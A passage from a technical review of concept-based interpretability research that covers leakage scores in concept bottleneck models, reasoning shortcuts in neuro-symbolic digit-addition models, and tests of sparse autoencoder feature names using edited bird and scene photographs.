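Λ requires images in which someone has set the irrelevant factors. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) uses only ordinary test data with labels for the concepts and the task. It compares what a learned concept reveals with what the true concept reveals.

The *concepts-task leakage* score, or CTL, of concept i is

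CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's reading for it, y is the task label, and H(y) is the label's entropy. The *interconcept leakage* score, or ICL, does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) · H(cⱼ)))

One of their examples is a task in which the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose that the concepts are independent, each is present half the time, and the first variable has learned these readings:

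| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct answer | Reading for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the variable matches concept 1 every time. But any reading above 0.2 also means the answer is yes. The true concept removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer and the reading removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62. The reading also carries some information about concept 2. If the second variable is a clean copy of its concept, ICL for the pair is 0.41.

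In research on concept-based models, an "intervention" usually means replacing the model's reading of a concept with the concept's true value, without changing the image. Suppose the model's last step answers yes whenever the first reading is above 0.2. If a user replaces readings of 0.3 with the true value, 0, the model wrongly answers no in those cases, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

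Parisini and colleagues measure such damage by overwriting all the concepts and comparing the accuracy with that of a last step trained separately on the true concepts. They chose pairs of models that looked equally good by the usual measures. The gap is in percentage points:

| Data | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Gap after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table | 99.3% and 99.5% | 99.0% and 99.1% | 0 and 30.1 |
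| dSprites | 99.3% and 99.2% | 96.5% and 96.5% | 0 and 13.9 |
| 3dshapes (coloured solids) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 0 and 67.4 |

In the last row, every concept was already on the correct side of the threshold, but setting the concepts to their exact true values made most of the answers wrong. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the gap ranged from 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions to 0.84 for 3dshapes, so CTL accounts for about 25% to 70% of the variation in the gap. CTL did better than an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, on all eight. ICL did slightly worse than the Oracle Impurity Score on three of them by Parisini and colleagues' own figures, although they say it did better on all eight.

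The gap is also an imperfect standard, as Parisini and colleagues point out. A large gap is a sure sign of leakage in a concept bottleneck model, but a small one does not rule it out. The scores can miss leakage too. A variable that lost information about its own concept and gained an equal amount about the task from elsewhere would have a CTL of zero. And because CTL examines one concept at a time, it can miss information that appears only when several variables are combined, as with the opposite corners.

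### Causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues trained models under different conditions and found four main causes.

One cause of leakage is putting too little weight on the concept labels. If training mostly rewards correct answers, the variables come to encode whatever helps with the answers. Putting more weight on the labels reduced leakage, but never to zero. Beyond a certain point, the models learned the task badly or leakage increased again.

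The minimum was also higher for models that store a yes-or-no concept as an unbounded number than for those that store it as a probability. A *hard* model trains the concepts separately from the task and passes on only yes or no, so it has no leakage. Both scores were close to zero for such models.

Missing concepts also cause labelled ones to carry extra information. When Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts, a last step trained on the true values of the rest was right only 66% to 84% of the time, down from nearly 100%. The models stored some of the missing information in the remaining concepts, and leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

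The fourth cause is a last step too simple for the task, which is awkward for name transfer because explanations depend on a last step that people can follow. Suppose the answer should be yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true concepts with a single cut-off can do this. But the model can adjust its readings, add them up and answer yes if the sum exceeds 1.3:

| True concepts | Readings | Sum | Answer | Sum of true values | Answer after overwriting |
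|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.4 | 1.4 | yes | 1 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 | yes | 1 | no |
| 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | no | 2 | yes |

All the readings are on the correct side of 0.5, and all four answers are right. When someone replaces the readings with the true values, three of the answers become wrong. The explanation is still a simple sum, but its variables now contain complexity that a reader won't see. In the experiments, making the last step too simple increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

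### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) argues that the evidence that leakage does harm is often inconclusive, and that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model needs extra information to recognise reptiles reliably if nobody has labelled "scales". He assumes that users will rarely give up much accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies in support.

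He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part C̄ᵢ for the concept itself and a remainder Rᵢ.

- **Sufficiency.** The remainders contain everything about the answer that the input reveals and the concepts do not.
- **Localisation.** What concept i adds to the prediction of the answer is in C̄ᵢ, the part that a user overwrites.

To encourage this, he adds a term to training that overwrites all the concepts with their true values and penalises the model if its answer is then wrong. He proves that minimising this term maximises sufficiency if the concepts are already localised and the last step is flexible enough. He has no such proof for localisation, but suggests that it emerges because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the overwritten values directly is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

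His main example identifies 200 bird species with only 22 of the 112 available attributes. He compares a standard model with very little leakage and a *hybrid* model, which has 500 unlabelled variables beside the 22 named ones:

| Measure | Low-leakage model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The concept score is the chance that a photograph with an attribute gets a higher reading for that attribute than a photograph without it. The hybrid was much more accurate, predicted the concepts almost equally well, and improved when users overwrote its concepts. A hybrid of this size trained without the extra term did not improve when users did this.

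He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the low-leakage model. Two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the low-leakage model. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses concepts much as the low-leakage model does.

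That comparison leaves out the combined effect of the smaller weights. For example, five concepts, each with a weight of 2 and a reading of 1, add 10 to a score, while 500 unlabelled variables, each with a weight of 0.1 and the same reading, add 50. The five largest weights would all belong to concepts, even though most of the score came from unlabelled variables.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm. Some leaky models stopped responding usefully to corrections when concepts were missing, and he considers concerns about changed inputs and misleading shortcuts legitimate. In a test with only 9 of 85 animal attributes, models that kept the extra information within the concept readings lost accuracy as users entered true values, even with his training term, because each correction erased some of that information.

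### Where the two sides differ

Both sides agree that models with incomplete concepts tend to leak, and that some leaky models respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the second point as evidence that leakage can be harmless, while Parisini and colleagues take it as evidence that corrections are a poor test for leakage.

*Concept embedding models* represent each concept by vectors instead of a single number, and their training includes random corrections. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors contain much extra information about the task. In two of five datasets, the vector that a correct intervention selects also contained more information about the answer than the alternative did. A user's correction may therefore improve the answer partly because the selected vector already contains information about it.

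The underlying disagreement is about what interpretability means. For Parisini and colleagues, a model is interpretable if its output can be traced to the concept readings alone. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that the field has no agreed, measurable definition, so he relies on concept accuracy, response to corrections and the weights of the last step. But the definition Parisini and colleagues use can be tested. The hybrid fails if it assigns different species to two birds with the same 22 readings, which it must be able to do for the unlabelled variables to improve its accuracy.

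Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the model's answer with the correct one. If a model uses only its 22 attributes, those attributes fully explain why it answered "sparrow", even if the bird is a finch and the model would have needed more attributes to recognise it.

The two sides also use "leakage" for different things. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information that passes through separate, unlabelled variables. Under the 2023 definition, Λ depends only on the named variables, so the hybrid's "black wings" variable could be perfectly aligned, with no leakage. Its name would then be right even though the explanation would be incomplete, whereas the name of the leaky "tail" variable is misleading.

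When important concepts are missing and no one can supply them, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based approach, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga prefers an accurate model with a partial explanation. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If separate variables carry the information about spread, the explanation can at least show how much they add to the score. If the "tumour grade" variable carries it, the doctor sees only a high grade, and correcting the grade would also change the information about spread that the model uses.

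## Digit recognisers that add correctly with the wrong concepts

Leaky variables still match their labels. But labelling every concept is expensive, so some developers label only the answers and supply a rule that links concepts to answers. Suppose a network reads two pictures of handwritten digits, one at a time, and a fixed rule adds the two readings. The developers train the network on the correct sum for each pair, without labelling the individual digits. The rule treats the readings as digits, so the readings have names from the start.

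DeepProbLog is a *neuro-symbolic* model, meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules. It calculates the probability of the answer 6 by adding the probabilities of all pairs of readings that make 6, such as 0 and 6, 1 and 5, or 3 and 3. Training rewards all these pairs equally, whatever the pictures show.

### Six ways to read the even digits

Let the training data contain many pictures of only four sums:

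- 0 + 6 = 6
- 2 + 8 = 10
- 4 + 6 = 10
- 4 + 8 = 12

Call the network's reading for a 0 t. To get the first sum right, it has to read a 6 as 6 − t. The third sum then requires 4 + t for a 4, the fourth requires 8 − t for an 8, and the second requires 2 + t for a 2. Readings can't exceed 9, so t can be anything from 0 to 5:

| t | Reads 0 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 4 as | Reads 6 as | Reads 8 as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
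| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

Every row gives the correct total for all four sums. With t = 1, for example, the network reads 4 + 6 as 5 + 5. More pictures of the same four sums wouldn't help, because they fit every row equally well.

The model would also get some new sums right. With t = 1, it reads 0 + 8 as 1 + 7 and 2 + 6 as 3 + 5, and gets 8 both times. The errors cancel whenever one digit is 0, 2 or 4 and the other is 6 or 8. But the model reads 0 + 2 as 1 + 3 and gets 4. Including 0 + 2 = 2 or 4 + 4 = 8 in the training data would therefore rule out every value of t except 0.

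A person can find the error by showing the network a picture of one known digit and checking the reading instead of a sum. One picture is enough because all five digits are misread in every row except t = 0. If she shows all five digits in order, the readings rise at every step only when t = 0. Every row would pass a test for disentanglement, because each reading depends on only one digit.

### Counting reasoning shortcuts

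Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of reading concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. They assume that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. Let α turn the true concepts g into the model's readings, and let β be the rule. The number of solutions with definite readings is then the number of maps α for which

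β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

One of these maps leaves every concept as it is, and all the others are shortcuts.

The paper's digit experiment uses the four sums above and four sums of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9). The even and odd digits each have six possible readings, which makes 36 solutions in total, 35 of them shortcuts. The paper gives 49 because it counts seven readings for each set. For the even digits, it includes one that reads an 8 as 2 and one that reads an 8 as 9, but these would require reading a 4 as 10 and a 0 as −1, respectively. It also omits the valid reading in which an 8 is read as 3.

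Shortcuts can exist even if the training data contain every combination of concepts. For example, suppose a network must output whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. Of the eight combinations, four have an odd number and four have an even number. If the network processes all three bits together, it can replace any combination with any of the four that have the same answer, so there are 4⁴ · 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions. For the sums of all 100 pairs of digits, the same calculation gives about 5 · 10⁷⁸.

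Processing each bit or digit separately with the same network removes all these shortcuts. If the model must get 4 + 4 = 8 right and read both 4s alike, it can only read them as 4. Using the same network matters for the bits because separate networks could reverse two of them without changing the answer.

Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog and two other methods. The *semantic loss* uses another network to predict the answer and penalises readings that contradict that answer under the rule. *Logic tensor networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each method, they collected 30 models that fitted the training data almost perfectly. When the networks processed all the bits or digits together, every model for the bits had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of the models for the sums. No model had learned one when the networks processed each bit or digit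 separately.

### Remedies for the missing sums

Separate processing isn't enough for the even and odd digits, since the 36 solutions already assume it. Marconato and colleagues therefore tried three additions to training:

- **Redrawing.** The model also has to reconstruct the pictures from its readings and some variables for handwriting style.
- **Equal use.** Training rewards the network for using all ten readings about equally often.
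- **Labels.** The developers label the 4s and the 9s.

In principle, redrawing rules out any solution that reads two different digits alike, which leaves only two of the 36 solutions. One is correct, and the other reads every digit as the one five higher, wrapping around after 9, so that 0 is read as 5 and 6 as 1. Labels should do even better, because the reading for 4 determines the readings for all the even digits, and the reading for 9 determines those for all the odd ones.

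The experiments turned out differently. The table shows the F1 score for the digits, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for perfect readings:

| Addition to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and equal use | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
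| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The unmodified models scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums, although they read almost no digit correctly. In the runs that scored highest on the sums, DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network each read all ten digits as only three different values. This can happen with t = 3, which turns 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 into 3, 5, 7, 3 and 5, if the network also reads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as 3, 5, 3, 5 and 7.

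The count of solutions applies only to models that fit all the training signals perfectly, which training doesn't always achieve. With labels alone, for example, DeepProbLog still misread the 4s and 9s themselves. With the semantic loss, the further network produces the answer, so the model can predict the sums correctly even if the digits it reads don't add up to them.

Training on a second task worked better. In another experiment, the models saw only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A model can get all three sums right by misreading 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products rule out this misreading, because 1 × 3 = 3 but 0 × 4 = 0. But the products alone don't determine how a model reads the 2, since 0 times any digit is 0. The digit scores were at most 0.1 after training on sums, between 38 and 78 after training on products, and between 98 and 100 after training on both. However,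 developers can't always find a second task that uses the same concepts and has different ambiguities.

### Pedestrians and red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* also covers a driving task with a similar problem. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, so a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should. To find the error, someone would have to watch the "red light" variable and see it respond to a picture with a pedestrian and no light. Replacing the pedestrian with a red light and watching only the car's decision wouldn't reveal the error, because the car stops for both.

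Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that shortcuts do no harm if people only need correct answers to the original task. They matter when someone reuses the concepts or reads the explanation, which would cite a red light that isn't there. If an ambulance used the same variables with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it could mistake people in the road for a red light and drive on.

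On real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions but 39.4 for the concepts. Training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3 for the concepts, so shortcuts can't be the only cause of poor concept scores on this task. Marconato and colleagues found, for instance, that many annotations for left turns were wrong.

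### Rules that leave several readings open

A developer can look for shortcuts in the rule before training a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries, which are ways of exchanging concepts without breaking any constraint. Checking only two concepts at a time can miss shortcuts, and the paper constructs a case in which they come from longer cycles of exchanges.

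Rock, paper, scissors has such a cycle. Suppose a model is trained on pictures of two hands labelled only with the winner. If it mistook any two gestures for each other, it would predict the wrong winner whenever those two met. But if it reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it always predicts the right winner.

When the data leave several readings of a picture open, the model could at least spread its probability across them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal confidence in all of these readings. In the example with four sums, a picture of a 4 would get a probability of 1/6 for each reading from 4 to 9. A user would then know that the variable's name isn't justified.

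Many neuro-symbolic models can't do this without getting sums wrong, because they treat the readings of the two pictures as independent. If such a model read a 0 as t and a 6 as 6 − t, but chose t separately for each picture, the readings would add up to 6 only one time in six. To get the sums right, it has to use a single row of the table, and nothing in the data favours the correct row. Training several networks towards different solutions can get around this, because their disagreement reveals the ambiguity.

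### When the model also learns the rule

Most concept-based models also have to learn the rule that turns concepts into an answer, which gives them more ways to go wrong. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examine the task of saying whether the sum of two digits is odd. A model can solve it by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. For a version with only the smallest digits, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

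They consider the concepts recovered if each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, possibly in a different code, and the learned rule uses the same code. For example, the network may read every 0 as 7 as long as the rule treats 7 as zero. A person still has to find out what each code means, which she can do by showing the network one known picture of each digit.

Their main theorem says that training on answers alone recovers both the concepts and the rule under these conditions:

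- Each input determines its concepts, and the concepts determine the answer.
- No combination of definite readings and a definite rule fits all the training answers, apart from the correct one and its recodings.
- The model can't become more confident in an answer by dividing its probability between two sets of concepts that lead to different answers.
- The model fits the training data as well as possible.

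The second condition is the hardest to meet, since it depends on the task and the training data. Ordinary addition meets it when the model processes each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues compared models on addition, on the task with odd and even sums, and on *Clevr*, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. They matched each model's concepts to the annotations as well as possible before scoring them, with 1 as the highest score:

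| Task | Models | Score for answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 6 | 0.76 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Odd or even sum | 6 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| Clevr | 3 | 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.25 |

Four of the six models scored above 0.9 for concepts on addition. None of the nine results on the other two tasks reached 0.5. DeepProbLog, the only model that received the correct rule, scored 0.99 for concepts on addition but only 0.43 on odd and even sums, where the rule allows many readings.

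Redrawing and equal use had helped in some combinations on the earlier sums, but they didn't improve the concepts here. Redrawing can stop a model from reading 1 and 3 as the same digit, but not from swapping them, which never changes whether a sum is odd. Training the network to give similar readings for altered versions of the same picture made it merge fewer digits, but it didn't make the readings correct.

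In a final test, the training data left out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model trained on answers alone scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. It could have learned to subtract the second digit's parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) from the first's, which gives the right answer for every pair in training but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. Labelling all the digits raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40, because the model still had no examples of the rule applied to them. Training the model directly on the rule as well raised the score to 0.97.

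## Bird photographs that differ in one attribute

Unlike the digit networks, CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures and their captions, has no named readings to start from. It turns a photograph into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of unlabelled numbers, many of which respond to several unrelated things. So researchers often rewrite the embedding as a list of simpler variables and try to name those instead.

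Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how well names fit such variables in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched the variables to attributes that people had annotated in photographs, such as a spotted breast. Then they edited photographs to change one attribute and checked whether the matching variables responded. This is much the same procedure as name transfer, though they don't use that term, and they applied it to thousands of photographs.

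### How an autoencoder splits a concept

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each *feature* has a fixed direction d and, for each photograph, an activation z that says how much of this direction the embedding contains. With embedding x and a dictionary of L features, the two steps are

z = σ(W(x − b))

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L

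Here W and b are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets most activations to zero. For a photograph of a yellow bird, z might be 3 for feature 12, 1 for feature 301 and 0 for all the others. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x closely with few active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to language models before it spread to vision.

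The autoencoder is trained without reference to human concepts, and because training favors few active features, it can split one concept across several features. Suppose half the birds in a collection are yellow, half are striped, and the two properties are independent. With one feature for "yellow" and one for "striped", an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 feature is active per photograph. The autoencoder could instead learn three features, for birds that are only yellow, only striped, or both, leaving no single feature that means "yellow". One of these three is active in three quarters of the photographs and none in the rest, so the average falls to 0.75. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses a similar toy model to show that splitting reduces the number of active features.

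Larger dictionaries can contain more such splits. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) discusses an example in which a small dictionary has one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text), while larger ones have separate features for digits, letters and other characters in base64. The paper argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting concepts that form a hierarchy, so a split may come from the method and reveal little about the network.

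A general feature can also persist but miss some of the cases it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specialises in that name. Dictionaries that are too small may instead merge frequently co-occurring concepts into one feature, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

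Testing one feature at a time can therefore miss a concept that several features share. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests that its own method may miss such concepts because it would detect only a diluted signal from each feature.

### Matching features to attributes

Klotz and colleagues start with CUB, a collection of bird photographs annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes. For each feature, they mark every photograph 1 if the feature's activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, then compare these marks with the annotations.

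Take eight photographs, of which the first four show a spotted breast, and two features:

| | Photographs 1 to 8 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted breast" | 11110000 | | | |
| Feature A | 11000000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Feature B | 00110001 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 11110001 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.89 |

*Precision* is the share of photographs with the feature on that have the attribute, and *recall* is the share of photographs with the attribute for which the feature is on. F1 combines them:

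F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Neither feature alone matches the attribute well, but the attribute is nearly always present when at least one of them is on. The only error is photograph 8.

To find such combinations, Klotz and colleagues developed an algorithm called *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit*. For the eight photographs it works like this:

1. Compare every feature with the attribute and choose the best one, here A.
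2. Remove the photographs that A covers from the attribute, which leaves 00110000.
3. Compare every feature with this remainder and choose the best one, here B.
4. Join A and B by OR, so that the pair counts as on if either feature is on. Keep B if this raises F1, as it does here from 0.67 to 0.89.
5. Continue until the next feature no longer helps or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

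The result is a block, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit variables for the heated metal, except that one feature may belong to several blocks.

Searching by F1 can end too early. Let a third feature C be on for the first six photographs. Its F1 is 0.80, so the algorithm would choose it before A. Nothing would then remain to cover, and the match would stay at 0.80. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing features by a variant that gives precision more weight:

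F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

A scores 0.83 and C scores 0.71 by this measure. The algorithm starts with A, then adds B, which raises the score to 0.89. F0.5 usually gave the best matches in the experiments.

Removing the photographs already covered matters too. A simpler method would take the features with the highest individual scores, but these may all cover the same photographs and each adds its own errors. With ten features per attribute, this method scored 0.08 and 0.16 for two autoencoders on everyday photographs, while Matching Pursuit scored 0.34 and 0.40. (These scores are improvements over an untrained autoencoder.)

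OR works when the autoencoder has split a concept into cases, such as yellow birds with and without stripes, but not when it has split the concept into parts that must occur together. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a striped belly, for which one feature might respond to stripes and another to the belly. Joining these features by OR would also pick out striped wings and plain bellies, and the algorithm has no way to require both features at once. Their printed formula for the overall score joins the features by AND, but this is probably a misprint, since the algorithm and the later test use OR. Features A and B are never on together, so AND would give them a score of zero.

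The overall matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an accidental match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

### Editing the photographs

A feature can still match a concept well because it responds to the context in which the concept usually appears. In one autoencoder with 2,048 features, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active for four tennis photographs, one of which showed no ball. To test whether the feature responds to the ball itself, someone has to remove the ball and leave the rest of the scene unchanged, as with the cow and the mountain.

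No suitable pairs of natural photographs existed. *SUB* (2025) had produced 38,400 images of birds with unusual attributes to test concept bottleneck models, but it pairs different birds, not the same bird before and after a change. Klotz and colleagues made two collections of their own with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs:

- **synCUB** contains 2,933 pairs of bird photographs. Flux2 receives a photograph and a second picture that shows the new attribute, and changes, for instance, a solid breast to a spotted one. The edits cover 43 attributes.
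- **synCOCO** contains 2,534 pairs based on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Flux2 removes one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas. It never adds objects, since a car in place of a table would look absurd.

When a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, two annotations change, because the solid attribute disappears and the spotted one appears. The test uses both.

To check the edits, Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier on the original photographs and flagged every pair for which it got an edited attribute wrong, before or after the change. Four of the researchers reviewed the flagged pairs, which made up 54% of the bird pairs, and removed 130. In a later blind check of a mix of flagged and unflagged pairs, they rejected 10.7% of the previously unreviewed, unflagged ones. They conclude that at most about 10% of the pairs in synCUB are still faulty. The true rate may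 be slightly higher, because the blind check also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs, while the first review had removed only about 8% of them.

For synCOCO, they reviewed every pair they kept. The review was necessary, since they rejected 36% of the pairs the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object remained.

These checks test whether the intended change occurred better than they test whether anything else changed. The classifier's result depends only on the edited attributes. The reviewers noted unintended changes to other attributes, but judging by the appendix, bird pairs with such changes seem to have counted as valid and been kept. If Flux2 also alters the wing when adding spots to the breast, a wing feature may respond, and a feature that mixes breast and wing may look better or worse than it is.

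One way to reduce this problem is to repeat the edits with a second image generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and models describe scenes after an object disappears, did this for all its edits with a generator of a different type. Its main findings held, so they probably don't depend on the peculiarities of one generator. Klotz and colleagues used only Flux2. Having Flux2 redraw some birds without changing any attribute would also help, because any feature that switched would be responding to the redrawing.

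*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) offers an automatic measure of how concentrated a change is. It encodes both images with a separate model and takes the differences Δ between the two lists of d numbers:

Sparsity = (√d − |Δ|₁/|Δ|₂) / (√d − 1)

|Δ|₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and |Δ|₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four numbers, the result is 1 if only one changes, 0.59 if two change equally, and 0 if all four do. But a low result proves little unless each number in the separate model stands for one property, which is what name transfer is supposed to establish in the first place.

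### TAPAScore

The *Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score*, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched blocks switch in the right direction. For each pair of photographs, let

δ_add = (state after the edit) − (state before it), for the block of the attribute that appears

δ_rem = the same difference for the block of the attribute that disappears

A block's state is 1 if at least one of its features is on and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and

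TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose four edits change a solid breast to a spotted one:

| Pair | "Spotted" block | "Solid" block | δ_add | δ_rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off → on | on → off | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | off → on | on → on | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | on → on | on → off | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | off → off | off → on | 0 | 1 |

Δ_add is 2/4 = 0.5 and Δ_rem is −1/4 = −0.25, so the TAPAScore is 0.75. Perfect blocks would score 2. In synCOCO, where objects only disappear, Δ_add counts as zero and the maximum score is 1, so scores for the two collections are not directly comparable.

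The OR in each block makes some failures more likely, because a block switches off only if all its features do. A single feature that responds to the tennis court is enough to keep "sports ball" on after the ball is gone.

### What happened with larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without captions. Dictionary sizes ranged from 128 to 4,096. They compared four types:

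- **TopK** keeps the 32 most active features for each photograph.
- **BatchTopK** applies the limit to a batch of photographs, so that some can use more features than others.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature.
- **Matryoshka** learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

They first checked whether their scores differed between trained autoencoders and two substitutes, untrained autoencoders and random activations. The matching score was clearly lower for both substitutes, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. An untrained feature may well switch when a photograph changes, but there is no reason to expect it to switch in the right direction more often than in the wrong one.

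Established scores did worse. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* to measure the similarity between images that activate a feature. This score hardly changed. Another score, which measures how well the features preserve the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

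*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust such substitutes. All 27 of its autoencoders reconstructed embeddings well, with R² of at least 0.89, but the MonoSemanticity score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including one based on how well a language model could name a feature and predict its activations.

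In the bird photographs with CLIP, matching was best at 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, but kept improving up to 2,048 for TopK and 4,096 for JumpReLU. The response to edits followed a different course:

| Type | Birds, CLIP | Everyday scenes, CLIP | Birds, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls at large sizes | peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less sharply |
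| BatchTopK | follows the matching score | falls at large sizes | fairly stable |
| JumpReLU | fairly stable | falls only at 4,096 | peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |
| Matryoshka | follows the matching score | rises until 2,048, then levels off | best at the largest sizes |

(The entries describe blocks of up to three features. With DINOv2 on everyday scenes, the response fell only mildly at the largest sizes.)

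TopK gives the clearest warning against choosing a dictionary by how well its features match the annotations. On the bird photographs with CLIP, larger dictionaries contained features that matched better but responded worse to real changes, so their names were less reliable. Larger dictionaries aren't always worse, since Matryoshka did best with the largest ones on birds with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise, which seems a reasonable starting point but still needs checking for each model.

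They also compared the two scores across all autoencoder types and sizes with CLIP. For birds, autoencoders with better matches tended to respond better. For everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero with blocks and negative with single features. Klotz and colleagues write that matching and response "largely agree", but this describes the birds better than the everyday scenes, where the matching score barely predicted whether the names would still hold after an edit.

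The experiments don't establish why larger dictionaries can respond worse. Context is one likely cause, since a larger dictionary may contain a feature for tennis that fits the annotation "sports ball" better than any feature in a smaller one but stays on when the ball disappears. Splitting may also contribute. If ten features share "spotted breast", a block of three can't include them all, and an edited bird may activate one of the other seven. When Klotz and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 20 features for one autoencoder, half of the attributes used more than five features, and a few used more than ten.

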